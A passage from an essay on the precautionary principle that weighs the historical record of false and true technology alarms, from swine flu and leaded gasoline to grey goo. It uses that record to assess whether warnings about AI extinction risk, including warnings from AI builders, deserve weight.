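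Five of the agency's 34 case studies describe precautionary action, and the agency cites them as evidence that the precautionary principle reduces harm and costs to society. Many of the other studies deal with substances now known to be hazardous. They show the damage done by late action but can't show how often early action would have been a mistake.

### The people harmed by delay

Delay also harms people, although nobody can usually name them. Suppose an AI model would help doctors save 10,000 lives a year. If it were held back for six months, 5,000 patients would die who could have been saved, and for them the loss would be as permanent as any that Jonas feared.

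Supporters of precaution can reply that the formula already counts these people. If the danger is a million deaths, the threshold is 0.5 percent if delay would avert all of them and 2.5 percent if it would avert a fifth. Anyone who wants to hold the model back then has to argue that the probability of the danger meets the threshold, and openly acknowledge that 5,000 people would die because of the delay.

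The reply works only if the delay ends. Nobody can ever prove a model completely safe, so a developer that waits for proof has in effect banned it. Jonas's absolute rule sets no point at which the waiting should stop. It is better to repeat the calculation each month, comparing what another month's delay would avert with what would be lost by waiting. The early months of testing will probably reveal the most, so *e* for each further month should fall until waiting is no longer worthwhile.

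### Tiny chances of vast harms

Another difficulty is that the threshold shrinks toward zero as the possible harm grows, as the bottom row of the table shows. If someone claims that a new model has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a harm ten billion times as large as the benefit of releasing it, and delay would avert that harm, then under the formula the model should be held back. Almost anyone can invent a story with a chance that small. A critic can just as easily invent the opposite story, in which the delayed model would have stopped a plague that kills everyone, and the decision then depends on which made-up number is larger.

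Jonas is especially open to this objection. He held that a mere possibility, too uncertain to support a prediction, is enough for working out moral principles, and his ban on gambling with humanity applies however unlikely the harm is. The vivid imagining he recommended may make the problem worse. Sunstein describes what he calls probability neglect, citing an experiment in which people who faced a possible electric shock thought about the shock and paid little attention to how likely it was.

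One remedy is to consider a danger only if someone can offer a mechanism and some evidence for it, so that the fear has more support than an invented opposite. Landau-Taylor's demand for an argument with no missing steps would do this. But it could also rule out a real danger, because under Collingridge's dilemma the evidence may be thin while the danger is still easy to address.

The objection applies only to chances so small that nobody can estimate them. A person who puts the chance of disaster at 1 or 5 percent isn't relying on a trick of arithmetic, any more than a passenger who refuses to board a plane with a 1 percent chance of crashing. The argument with that person is about whether the estimate is right.

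### Calabresi's evil deity

Guido Calabresi, an American legal scholar, used to give his first-year law students a puzzle about accepting harm. Futility Closet's *The Evil Deity* (2010) reproduces the version from his 1985 book, in which an evil deity offers the country any gift that would make life more pleasant, as long as it doesn't save lives. In return, the deity will choose a thousand young people at random each year to die horribly. Almost all the students refused. Calabresi then brought up the car, which at the time killed some 55,000 Americans a year, and asked what the difference was.

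The puzzle shows that people accept the car but would have refused it if they had heard its death toll first. Hearing the toll first may make people too fearful, so that they reject inventions they would later be glad to have. It could equally be that Americans gradually accepted deaths they would never have agreed to openly. Collingridge's dilemma would predict this, since the deaths mounted while people were arranging their lives around driving.

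A former student of Calabresi's takes the first view in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Covid-19, the Evil Genius, and How to Think about Societal Risks*. He objects that the puzzle casts each student as a central planner who sentences strangers to death. Many people might answer differently if asked whether they would accept a one-in-6,000 chance of dying each year for the convenience of the car, especially since drivers can lower their own risk by staying sober and careful.

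This reply applies better to drivers than to pedestrians. *The Car Was Sold as Freedom. AI Was Sold With a Warning* (Wittasek, 2026) reports that 7,080 of the 39,254 people who died on American roads in 2024 were on foot. A person whose bank is robbed with the help of an AI model is in a similar position, because she may never have used the model and can't protect herself by using it more carefully.

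The car is a poor counterexample to Jonas because his rule doesn't cover the kind of harm cars cause. A country that loses 55,000 people a year to cars can count the deaths and decide to build safer ones. Calabresi's puzzle is a good reason not to reject every technology that will kill some people, but it doesn't justify accepting a chance of losing everyone.

Wittasek, a fire-protection engineer, adds that the public heard about the car's benefits before its dangers, and that the order was reversed for AI. The first American car advertisement, in 1898, carried the line "Dispense With a Horse". In May 2023 the heads of three of the largest AI companies signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. If Calabresi's students were typical, a warning like that would make the public more hostile to AI than to an equally dangerous product whose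 makers had given no warning. Public hostility is therefore a poor basis for estimating *p*.

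## How often past alarms were false

The share of past warnings that proved false might be a better guide to the probability of danger than public hostility. If nine in ten had proved false, a government could reasonably presume that the next one was false too. Researchers who have tried to count false alarms have reached very different results. One group accepted only 4 of 88 alleged false alarms as false. Another examined 26 alarms and concluded that none had been correct.

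### The 88 alleged false alarms

While preparing its first volume on missed warnings, published in 2001, the European Environment Agency asked industry representatives for cases in which precaution had proved unnecessary, but it received no suitable examples. Hansen and colleagues searched for such cases in a 2007 study. Hansen and Tickner described that work in more detail in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for the agency's 2013 volume.

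The researchers searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", and interviewed people in universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases that somebody had called false positives. Most came from a few works, including an edition of the American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times* (1997), a catalog of scares from the previous half-century.

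The researchers counted a case as a regulatory false positive if a government had acted to reduce a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67 percent or more) that the risk did not exist. They looked first at reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then at reviews by national agencies, and turned to individual journal articles only when they found neither. They usually rejected cases on which scientific panels disagreed.

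The agency's chapter lists its verdict on each case, and the verdicts add up as follows.

| Verdict | Cases | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | Scientists dispute the evidence or lack enough of it | Mobile phones, genetically modified organisms |
| Real risk | 28 | The hazard exists and people or nature are exposed to it | Acid rain, radon in homes, secondhand smoke and lung cancer |
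| Unregulated alarm | 11 | No government acted | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| "Too narrow a definition of risk" | 7 | Critics dismissed one harm and overlooked another | Nuclear power, hair dyes |
| Risk-risk trade-off | 6 | Reducing one risk could increase another | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | Both conditions hold | Swine flu, saccharin, food irradiation, Southern corn leaf blight |

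The artificial sweetener saccharin caused bladder cancer in rats, so in 1977 the United States required a warning label. Scientists now generally agree that the mechanism is specific to rats. Food irradiation uses radiation to kill bacteria and insects. The US Food and Drug Administration allowed irradiated canned bacon in 1963 but withdrew permission in 1968, after a review found problems such as fewer surviving offspring in animals that ate irradiated food. A WHO review in 1981 found the technique safe for consumers at ordinary doses. Testing had been difficult, partly because animals refused to eat food irradiated heavily enough to provide a safety margin.

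The corn blight case involved no restriction. After a fungus devastated the 1970 crop, the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn in 1971. The blight came back as the department expected, but did much less damage, probably because the weather had changed. The swine flu case doesn't count either, because swine flu was not a technology. That leaves only two of the 88 cases in which a government needlessly held back a product or a technique.

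### The swine flu vaccinations of 1976

In January 1976, soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, began falling ill with a flu virus similar to the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. *Swine Influenza A Outbreak, Fort Dix, New Jersey, 1976* (Gaydos, Top and colleagues, 2006) reports 13 identified patients, one of whom died. Blood tests suggested that the virus had infected as many as 230 recruits, and none of the patients interviewed had been near pigs, so it was evidently spreading from person to person.

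Scientists had several reasons to fear a pandemic in 1976. Major flu epidemics seemed to arrive every eleven years, most recently in 1946, 1957 and 1968. Another theory held that dangerous strains returned after sixty or seventy years. No new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic. Sencer and Millar (2006) explain in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* that there was also a deadline. Manufacturers grew vaccine in fertilized eggs and had just finished that year's supply. Once they slaughtered the roosters, as they usually did at that point, they could not resume production for several months.

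One member of the government's vaccine committee proposed making the vaccine and storing it until the virus reappeared. David Sencer, who ran the Center for Disease Control, thought that distributing it at that point would take too long. In 1957, clinics had used only about a quarter of their doses before the big outbreaks started. In March 1976, President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole population. He later said that people ought to "gamble on the side of caution".

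The pandemic never came, and nobody isolated the virus outside Fort Dix. Health workers vaccinated 45 million people in ten weeks. Doctors then noticed cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, among vaccinated people. Officials halted the program on December 16. *Vaccine Hesitancy* estimates about one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or roughly 450 in all, although later studies disagreed about the size of the effect. The federal government spent over $100 million on the program, and states spent another $24 million. More than 4,100 lawsuits followed, and the government paid $83 million in compensation.

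The 1976 swine flu alarm was false, but the decision to act on it may still have been sound. The 1957 pandemic had killed about 70,000 Americans and cost the American economy $7 billion. Counting only money, a $135 million vaccination program that prevented a loss of that size would be worthwhile if the chance of a pandemic exceeded about 2 percent. If vaccination prevented only half the loss, the threshold would be about 4 percent. Nobody in March 1976 could confidently have put the chance below 4 percent.

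The case for continuing was weaker. British researchers had given the virus to six volunteers, and four developed minor symptoms. An American study of monkeys also suggested the disease was mild. By autumn no outbreak had appeared anywhere. Storing the vaccine at that stage would have kept most of the protection and avoided most of the injuries. Edwin Kilbourne, a virologist who helped develop the vaccine, still defends immediate vaccination in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*. Sencer and Millar agree that overreaction is the better error when lives are at stake, but they concede that the decision to start vaccinating based on Fort Dix alone, over which Sencer lost his job, deserves serious debate.

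### Weaknesses in the count

Critics of regulation had already picked out the 88 cases as false alarms, so the sample should contain far more false alarms than a fair selection of warnings would. Finding only four real ones shows how unreliable the critics' lists are. It can't show what share of all warnings are false, because the researchers did not include warnings that nobody disputes. Hansen and Tickner also conclude that false alarms are rare compared with missed warnings, but their evidence doesn't support this, since the agency had chosen its missed warnings because they were missed.

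The standard of proof also keeps the number of confirmed false alarms low. Showing that something does not cause cancer is very hard, and the WHO's cancer agency had classified only one substance as probably not causing it. A baseless cancer scare could therefore remain undecided for decades. Cox (2007) argues in *Regulatory False Positives* that the researchers were less strict about classifying risks as real. He says they mistook regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions for true values and treated some ambiguous statistical associations as proof of harm. In his view, such criteria could classify even nonexistent risks as real. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might classify some cases differently, but doubt that this would change the overall result.

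Counting only risks that governments regulated leaves out some very damaging false alarms. In 1998 a study of 12 children suggested that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine might be linked to autism. Large studies found no link, and in 2004 ten of the paper's authors retracted that interpretation. Health agencies kept recommending the vaccine, so the alarm counts as unregulated. But many British parents refused the vaccine, and in 2013 the Swansea area of Wales had a measles outbreak with more than a thousand reported cases. The unregulated category also includes true alarms, such as the one over the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured so many women that its manufacturer went bankrupt.

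If the four accepted cases are the only false alarms, the share is 5 percent. If every undecided and unregulated case is also false, there are 47 false alarms, or 53 percent. The study is compatible with any share in that range, even if every case it classifies as real is accepted.

When the 2013 chapter appeared, it was still undecided whether mobile phones cause brain tumors. Most reviews had found no danger from less than ten years of use, but a few studies had found slightly more brain tumors among people who had used phones for longer. A 2020 analysis by Joel Moskowitz and four Korean colleagues again reported a link with tumors, which Skeptic disputes. In 2024 a WHO-commissioned review of 63 studies concluded with moderate certainty that mobile phones probably do not cause brain cancer, even after ten or more years of use. Brain cancer rates had not risen along with phone use.

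The fear about mobile phones now looks like a false alarm. It is less clearly a regulatory false positive, since most governments only gave advice, though France banned advertising phones to children under 14. The fear about fields from power lines has also come to look more like a false alarm. Hansen and Tickner left open whether it was one, whereas the sociologist Allan Mazur, in *True Warnings and False Alarms* (2004), found that research did not support a noticeable increase in leukemia.

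### A count with the opposite result

Hansen and Tickner favor precaution, and their study supports it. Armstrong, Green and Soon (2011), in *Research on Forecasting for the Manmade Global Warming Alarm*, have the opposite sympathies. In testimony to a committee of the US Congress, they called for the government to stop funding climate research, and supported this with a study of 26 past alarms they considered similar to the one about global warming. They reported that none of the forecasts was correct, and that governments had intervened in 23 cases, never effectively and in 20 of them harmfully.

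Green (2011) explains in *The Global Warming Alarm* that experts and a literature search supplied 71 candidate alarms. The researchers kept those that forecast a human catastrophe, had backing from experts, politicians and the media, and came with calls for strong action. Armstrong and Green then scored each forecast themselves, giving −1 for a change in the wrong direction, 0 for little or no effect, and +1 for an accurate forecast.

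Armstrong and Green's list of failures includes asbestos and lung disease, secondhand smoke, acid rain, lead in gasoline and the destruction of the ozone layer. In *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles* (2013), the statistician Andrew Gelman checked the two cases he knew about. One was radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into homes and causes lung cancer. Armstrong and Green had scored it −1, which implies that breathing radon saves lives. The other was electrical wiring, which they had also scored −1. Gelman thought the evidence pointed to no effect and a score of 0.

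A scoring method that finds no correct warning among these 26 cases is not a usable measure of how often warnings fail, because the list includes asbestos, which has killed very large numbers of workers. Some other cases are harder to score. Mad cow disease killed 178 people in Britain, but some early projections had allowed for tens of thousands of deaths. The danger was real and the worst forecasts were wrong, so a researcher could count the warning as either correct or false.

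### Leaded gasoline and the ozone layer

In 1921 an engineer at General Motors discovered that adding a lead compound to gasoline stopped engines from knocking, and the fuel went on sale in 1923. In October 1924 five workers who had handled the compound at a New Jersey refinery died after suffering hallucinations and convulsions. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, warned that the greater danger was that exhaust fumes would slowly poison the public. The manufacturer suspended sales, and the US Surgeon General appointed a committee. In January 1926 the committee reported no good grounds for a ban but recommended further study because harm might take longer to appear. Sales resumed, and for about four decades the lead industry paid for most of the research.

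American regulators began cutting lead in gasoline in the 1970s. Americans' average blood lead level fell from 12.8 micrograms per deciliter in the late 1970s to 2.8 around 1990, mostly because of the change in fuel. The United States banned leaded gasoline for road vehicles in 1996, and in 2021 Algeria became the last country to stop selling it. Researchers estimated in 2022 that leaded gasoline had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, an average of 2.6 each.

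A count made in 1930 might well have listed this warning as a false alarm, because an expert committee had looked for harm and found little. The harm was real, but it was spread thinly over a whole population and took decades to establish. Recent warnings are especially likely to be misclassified, because any harm may not have been established yet.

The best-known warning that governments heeded was about damage to the ozone layer, which shields the ground from ultraviolet light. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift upward and destroy ozone. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by roughly a third. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in 1987 and strengthened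 it several times, and countries have since phased out about 99 percent of the chemicals it controls.

In a 2009 simulation by NASA scientists, two-thirds of the world's ozone disappeared by 2065 without these limits. Instead, the ozone layer should return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world and about 2066 over Antarctica, according to a 2022 United Nations assessment.

By 1994 critics had put the ozone warning on a list of environmental scares, and Armstrong and colleagues repeated the error in 2011. The warning can look mistaken because people acted on it and the ozone layer survived. A fair assessment compares the outcome with what would have happened if no one had acted. Scientists can make that comparison for ozone because they understand the chemistry and measured the damage while it was happening.

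An alarm can look false in hindsight because people acted on it. In the 1970s, scientists found that nitrites, which protect cured meat from botulism, can form cancer-causing compounds. In 1978, American regulators told bacon producers to use less nitrite and to add vitamin C or a similar chemical to block the reaction. Within a year, nearly all bacon had no measurable amounts of the compounds. The American Council on Science and Health later listed nitrites among the greatest unfounded scares, but by then the industry had removed much of the suspected danger.

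### The year-2000 bug

Many older computer programs stored years as two digits, so engineers feared that on January 1, 2000, the programs would read "00" as 1900 and fail. Companies and governments worldwide spent an estimated $300 billion or more finding and repairing the fault, and little went wrong when the day came.

The Y2K bug was real. Engineers found it in working software, and some cases went unfixed. A hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and 154 of them received wrong assessments of their risk of having a baby with Down syndrome. People disagree about the forecasts of blackouts, bank failures and food shortages, and about how much of the spending was necessary.

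Skeptics of the Y2K effort point to Italy, South Korea and other countries that prepared late and spent much less but had few serious failures. This is better evidence than most heeded warnings leave, because the late starters were close to an untreated comparison group. The comparison is still imperfect, because these countries ran many of the same American programs, which the suppliers had already repaired for everyone, and could copy methods that others had paid to develop. Some also depended less on computers. Most likely, repairing critical systems prevented real trouble, much of the other work could have waited until something broke, and the predictions of social collapse were wrong. Listing the whole episode as either a panic or a success would leave out most of these distinctions.

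### Railway fears, real and invented

Some commonly cited fears about past technologies may never have existed. Shimabukuro (2025), in an article written with help from an AI model, reports that critics of early locomotives expected speeds above twenty miles per hour to melt passengers' bodies or damage their brains. Stories like this are common, but little evidence supports the two most famous.

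In one story, Dionysius Lardner, a professor in London, said that passengers on fast trains would suffocate. Hooniverse, a car blog, found no record that he believed this. While advising a rival company, Lardner did wrongly criticize a railway that Isambard Kingdom Brunel was building, and Brunel's rebuttals made Lardner a laughingstock. That may be why people found the suffocation remark easy to believe.

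In the other story, a Bavarian college of doctors warned in 1835 that train travel would cause a madness called *delirium furiosum*. *When the World Shook*, an online history of the railways, credits the German researcher Michael Schmalenstroer with tracing the tale to the historian Heinrich von Treitschke, who wrote decades after the supposed warning. Bavaria had no college of that name in 1835, and searches of the archives found no such document. A blog and an unsigned website are weak sources, and a missing document doesn't prove that nobody wrote one, but people who cite the warning as fact should be able to produce it.

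The documented reactions to the railway were more sensible. Fyfe's *On the Opening of the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, 1830* describes landowners and tenants who fought the surveyors because the line threatened their land or work, and who at one point smashed surveying equipment with rocks. On the opening day, September 15, 1830, the locomotive *Rocket* ran over William Huskisson, a member of Parliament who had climbed down onto the track, and he died that evening. A coroner's jury called it an accident and cleared the company. Huskisson's famous death did little to keep people away. The line opened to the public the next day and carried 6,104 paying passengers in its first week.

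Train crashes became a regular danger as the railway network grew. In 1889 a runaway train near Armagh, in Ireland, killed 80 people, many of them children on a Sunday school outing. Parliament responded within months by requiring automatic brakes on passenger trains. Doctors argued for decades about "railway spine", the pain, numbness and terror that some survivors suffered without any visible wound. John Eric Erichsen, a London surgeon, blamed hidden damage to the spinal cord in 1866. Herbert Page, who worked for a railway company, blamed fright in 1883. Page was closer to the modern view, although his employer stood to benefit if the injuries were judged to be psychological. Charles Dickens, who survived a crash in 1865, had panic attacks on trains for the rest of his life.

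Railways were dangerous in the nineteenth century, and they became safer partly because people complained. A list of past alarms that includes the Bavarian doctors but leaves out the Armagh rail disaster makes people of the time look foolish for fearing them.

### Predictions that came true anyway

The blogger algon33 objects to such lists on different grounds in *The Doomers Were Right* (2025). The essay argues that many of the mocked predictions were accurate, but later generations decided the change was worth it and no longer feel the loss. Machines did put textile workers out of work, coffeehouses did help revolutionaries organize, and writing did reduce the need to memorize long poems, which few people can now recite.

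An alarm may be called false because the predicted change did not happen, or because it happened and did little harm. Lists of panics tend not to distinguish the two. People who now judge whether writing did harm grew up with books and never had the trained memory that Socrates wanted to protect. The essay concedes that its verdict in favor of books and looms reflects modern values, and that people in the past might consider modern life impoverished.

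Some of the essay's examples are overstated. It offers no measurements to support its strong claim that television destroyed people's ability to read complex works. By the essay's own account, critics also often predicted something much larger than what occurred. A warning that coffeehouses would destroy society was wrong even if coffeehouses did help bring down a few governments. A fair scorer would need to record both the size and the direction of the predicted harm. A favorable verdict in hindsight is also possible only for harms that people survive.

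### What rate the evidence supports

Mazur's book comes closest to a usable rate of false alarms because of how he chose his cases. He took 31 public controversies over technology and health, dating from 1948 to 1971, from a list Edward Lawless published in 1977. Lawless compiled it before scientists had settled many of the disputes, so he could not have chosen those cases by whether the warnings proved true. *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of the book in Resources, reports that Mazur judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 not.

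That makes 42 percent of the 31 cases false. With so few cases, the true figure could be between about 25 and 60 percent, even if they were a random sample. Some of the verdicts are also open to dispute. Hansen and Tickner took the scare over mercury in fish from Mazur's book as an alleged false alarm and classified it as a real risk. Changing that verdict would lower the rate to 39 percent.

The evidence supports a rough figure of four false alarms in ten for health warnings prominent enough to become public controversies. This contradicts both the claim that nearly all such warnings are false and the claim that false alarms are too rare to worry about. The figure doesn't cover warnings that attracted no attention, and none of these counts provides a rate for fears about jobs, morals or the end of civilization.

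Mazur also found that valid warnings usually differed from mistaken ones from the start. They more often came from ordinary research at a recognized scientific institution than from a government agency or campaign group, and more often appeared on their own than amid other scares. The amount of press hype did not help tell them apart. These signs are more informative than a single overall rate, but they can fail badly. Rachel Carson, whose *Silent Spring* (1962) warned about DDT, wrote as a journalist and citizen, soon after a false scare over cranberries and a real disaster with the drug thalidomide. Her warning looked doubtful by Mazur's signs, but she was right that DDT harmed birds.

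## Whether the record of past fears tells us anything about AI

Mazur's rate of false alarms applies to AI only if AI resembles the cases he counted. But people rarely cite a rate in everyday argument. They name one feared harm that never happened and conclude that the harms feared from AI won't happen either.

### The "coffeepocalypse"

In 2024 the blogger Scott Alexander attacked this argument, which he called the "coffeepocalypse" after an online thread about old fears of coffee. He parodied it by arguing that because somebody once wrongly believed halibut weren't fish, AI must be a kind of fish. He couldn't see why replacing halibut with coffee made the reasoning any better.

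He then tried to repair the argument with two readings of what people who use it might mean, but neither explains why anyone would bring up coffee. They might mean that most technologies turn out fine, but some of their favorite examples, such as overpopulation and global cooling, are not technologies. Or they might mean that prophecies of doom always fail. But the people who feared overpopulation and cooling expected many deaths, not human extinction, and disasters such as the Black Death, the Second World War and AIDS have killed huge numbers of people.

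Alexander also noticed an argument of the same form on his own side. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who warns about AI, tells how the physicist Ernest Rutherford declared nuclear chain reactions impossible less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard worked out the idea behind them. Alexander had admired this story as a caution against being too sure that nobody can build superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than any human). Put less kindly, the argument is that experts once wrongly called something impossible, so they may be wrong about AI as well. He admitted he had trouble explaining why this was any better than the coffee argument.

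Alexander thought both stories were of little use even as lessons in humility. Someone who doubts that her lottery ticket will win has no reason to change her mind when she meets a past winner. A single counterexample refutes only people who claim complete certainty, and few on either side do.

A better way to repair the argument is to treat the example as a reminder. Someone who mentions coffee may want listeners to recall marijuana, video games and other things people worried about needlessly. Alexander replied that they could just as easily recall tobacco, leaded gasoline and OxyContin, which people worried about too little. To justify preferring the first list, someone would have to show that needless panics outnumber ignored dangers, which he described as somewhere between never attempted and impossible. That is too pessimistic, since Mazur's book and the study of 88 alleged false alarms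 both attempted part of it. But the same difficulty affects psychological explanations of panic, including Juma's. People may be prone to fear new things, but they are also prone to ignore problems that are expensive to fix, and we can't tell which tendency is at work in the case of AI just by knowing that both exist.

Alexander's last attempt was to treat coffee as one small piece of evidence in a longer case. He compared it to the claim that Russia will defeat Ukraine because it has good tanks. The tanks don't settle the matter, but they could reasonably shift an observer's opinion a little. How much depends on how the speaker came across them. If a hundred things matter in a war, even the weaker side will be ahead on some of them, so a speaker who goes looking for Russian strengths is bound to find one. A strength that turned up in a random check would count for more. Most collections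 of old panics come from people who went looking for panics, so their examples should likewise count for less than randomly chosen ones would.

### What a sound version would need

A sound argument from history needs a sample of cases that weren't chosen for their outcomes. The cases must also resemble AI in the ways that matter, and these are harder to find. The usual reference class, "new technologies", is large but includes things as different as hair clips and nerve gas. Lists of mocked fears generally leave out chemical and nuclear weapons, which are technologies that governments restricted for good reason.

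Someone could instead choose a narrow class, such as weapons, and get a much more pessimistic forecast from a few cases. People who prefer the broad class answer that nobody has built the superhuman AI others fear, so nobody can know which narrow class it belongs in. That makes the broad class a reasonable starting point, just as "lying is wrong" is a reasonable starting rule, but it doesn't justify ignoring evidence about AI itself.

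A calculation with invented numbers shows why the choice of cases matters so much. Suppose again that 5 percent of new technologies are seriously dangerous, so out of 2,000, 100 are dangerous and 1,900 are harmless. Suppose also that there are two kinds of alarm. People raise the common kind over 60 percent of dangerous technologies and 40 percent of harmless ones. They raise the rare kind over 50 percent of dangerous technologies but only 5 percent of harmless ones.

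| | Common alarm | Rare alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous technologies that set it off | 60 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Harmless technologies that set it off | 760 of 1,900 | 95 of 1,900 |
| Chance of danger after an alarm | 60 in 820, about 7% | 50 in 145, about 35% |
| Chance of danger without an alarm | 40 in 1,180, about 3% | 50 in 1,855, about 3% |

The rare alarm misses more of the dangerous technologies than the common one, but it is much stronger evidence of danger when it occurs. Dangerous technologies are 1.5 times as likely as harmless ones to set off the common alarm, and ten times as likely to set off the rare one. Multiplying the starting odds of danger, 1 to 19, by these ratios gives odds of 1.5 to 19 after the common alarm and 10 to 19 after the rare one.

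Most of the rare alarms are still false, 95 out of 145, but a developer could still have good reason to act on one. If the harm is ten times the benefit lost by delaying, and delay would avert all of it, the developer should hold back when the chance that the alarm is true exceeds 10 percent. That means releasing after a common alarm and holding back after a rare one. We can therefore learn little about AI from a long list of false alarms until someone shows that the alarm over AI is of the same kind.

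### When the builders give the warning

The alarm over AI may be unusual partly because some of the people raising it build AI. Makers of earlier technologies usually promised too much. The Indian Express' *Tech leaders are all in on AI. The public, not so much* reports that promoters expected radio to bring perpetual peace and television to end war.

AI's builders make similar promises, but some of them also warn that their work could kill everyone. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe this could happen by the end of the decade, and that many executives sound calmer in public than in private. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend. According to NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'*, he agreed with Coxon and put the chance above 10 percent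 within the next decade. He thought present models posed little risk but worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI.

Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* objects that journalists treat people like Hubinger as authorities on extinction merely because they make the technology. The complaint is fair, because Hubinger knows a great deal about how Anthropic's models behave, but his estimate also depends on how fast future systems improve, how governments respond and whether a machine could overcome human resistance. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* calls such percentages guesswork that only seems mathematical, though a confident estimate near zero would be guesswork too.

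Other critics share Pitcher's suspicion that the builders profit from frightening people. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026) starts from the sociologist Stanley Cohen's model of a moral panic, in which the media exaggerate a minor incident, authorities denounce a marginal group as a threat to society, and their controls often outlast the panic. Luccioni and LaCroix argue that the AI panic is inverted, because its main promoters are the chief executives and chief scientists of the companies that sell AI, along with their investors, and the threat they describe is an imagined version of their own product. Claiming that a product could destroy civilization also implies that it is extremely powerful, and therefore valuable.

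They see other benefits for the companies. Strict licensing rules could burden small competitors more than established firms. Talk of extinction draws attention away from data centers' use of power and water, and from disputes over copyright and labor. They say that after the attack on Hugging Face, talk of "rogue" agents made a corporate security failure look like an unpredictable quirk of the technology.

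Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, takes a milder view. He thinks a sincere warning can still work as advertising, whether or not the speaker intends it, because customers may assume that a machine capable of ending civilization can also handle routine tasks such as email. This is in some tension with his own research on more than seventy AI commercials, where he found themes such as efficiency and the empowerment of entrepreneurs. Those themes suggest that companies sell convenience when they pay for advertising, though the danger might still impress investors.

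Warnings about AI might also scare investors off. Big Technology points out that the September warnings led politicians to call for hearings and pauses just as OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, had already complained that respected people telling end-of-the-world stories had done "a lot of damage" and were discouraging investment, The Indian Express reported in February.

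Coxon's warning is hard to explain as a sales pitch, because he gave up money to make it. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares in the company would have become his to keep. He still owns shares in OpenAI, but he also suggested that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable, which would be unlikely to raise the price of those shares. Other researchers who resigned over safety had worked for years and had presumably secured their shares first. Giving up shares doesn't remove every personal motive, because whistleblowers can also gain book deals, podcast appearances and jobs with campaign groups, according to Big Technology.

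The invented numbers can illustrate how much the marketing charge would weaken an alarm as evidence. Suppose the rare alarm comes from builders warning about their own technology, and a sales motive leads them to raise it over 30 percent of harmless technologies instead of 5 percent. The chance of danger after such an alarm then falls from about 35 percent to about 8 percent, which is still above the 5 percent chance before any alarm. History also gives little reason to think the figure is as high as 30 percent. Companies that sold radios, cars and televisions wanted their products to seem powerful too, but they did not advertise them as a threat to human survival.

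### Grey goo

Still, some warnings from people inside a field have not come true. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer K. Eric Drexler popularized nanotechnology, by which he meant tiny machines that build products atom by atom. He worried that the benefits, such as a cure for cancer, would lead readers to ignore the risks, so he described a worst case he called "grey goo", in which machines that copy themselves escape control and destroy life on Earth.

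In his book, he also calculated how quickly such machines could multiply. If one machine took 1,000 seconds to copy itself, and every copy did the same, there would be more than 68 billion machines after ten hours. In less than two days they would outweigh the Earth, if they never ran out of raw material. The idea of grey goo took up only two paragraphs and a note in the book, but it spread to magazines and novels. Prince Charles called on the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, to investigate the risks of nanotechnology. In 2004 the society reported that self-copying machines were too far off to concern regulators.

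That year Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued in a paper that factories could build things atom by atom more simply and efficiently without machines that copy themselves, so nobody would have a reason to do the difficult engineering that a runaway machine requires. Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, called the scenario "an obsolete distraction", although he accepted that no law of physics forbids it. He still thought it would have been irresponsible to describe the benefits without the risks, but he wished he had chosen a duller name. He thought the fear had hindered research and distracted from the chief danger, which was what people would choose to do with the technology in a competitive world.

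The grey goo warning had a mechanism and numbers and came from the field's best-known advocate, yet it failed, so none of these features guarantees that an alarm is sound. But the reason it failed doesn't fully apply to AI. Drexler concluded that nobody had any incentive to build the dangerous machine, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic are both trying to build AI that improves itself. Drexler was also describing machines that nobody knew how to make, while AI researchers start from models they use every day. Hubinger's main fear is more like grey goo, because it is about a superintelligence that doesn't exist yet. If self-improvement turns out to be much harder than the companies expect, that fear could also prove unfounded.

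A single case can't show how often builders' alarms are false, and some have been correct. In 1945 a group of physicists from the atomic bomb project warned of a nuclear arms race, and one followed. One proposal for settling how often such alarms are false was to spend up to $20,000 on a dataset of past predictions that a new technology would bring catastrophe. For each prediction, researchers would record whether several people working on the technology believed it was dangerous, and whether the argument could have survived scrutiny at the time.

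Nobody appears to have published such a dataset since. Techlashed and Pessimists Archive collect panics, so they leave out the warnings that proved right. Mazur's cases come closest, but they concern health and are more than fifty years old.

### The missing extinctions

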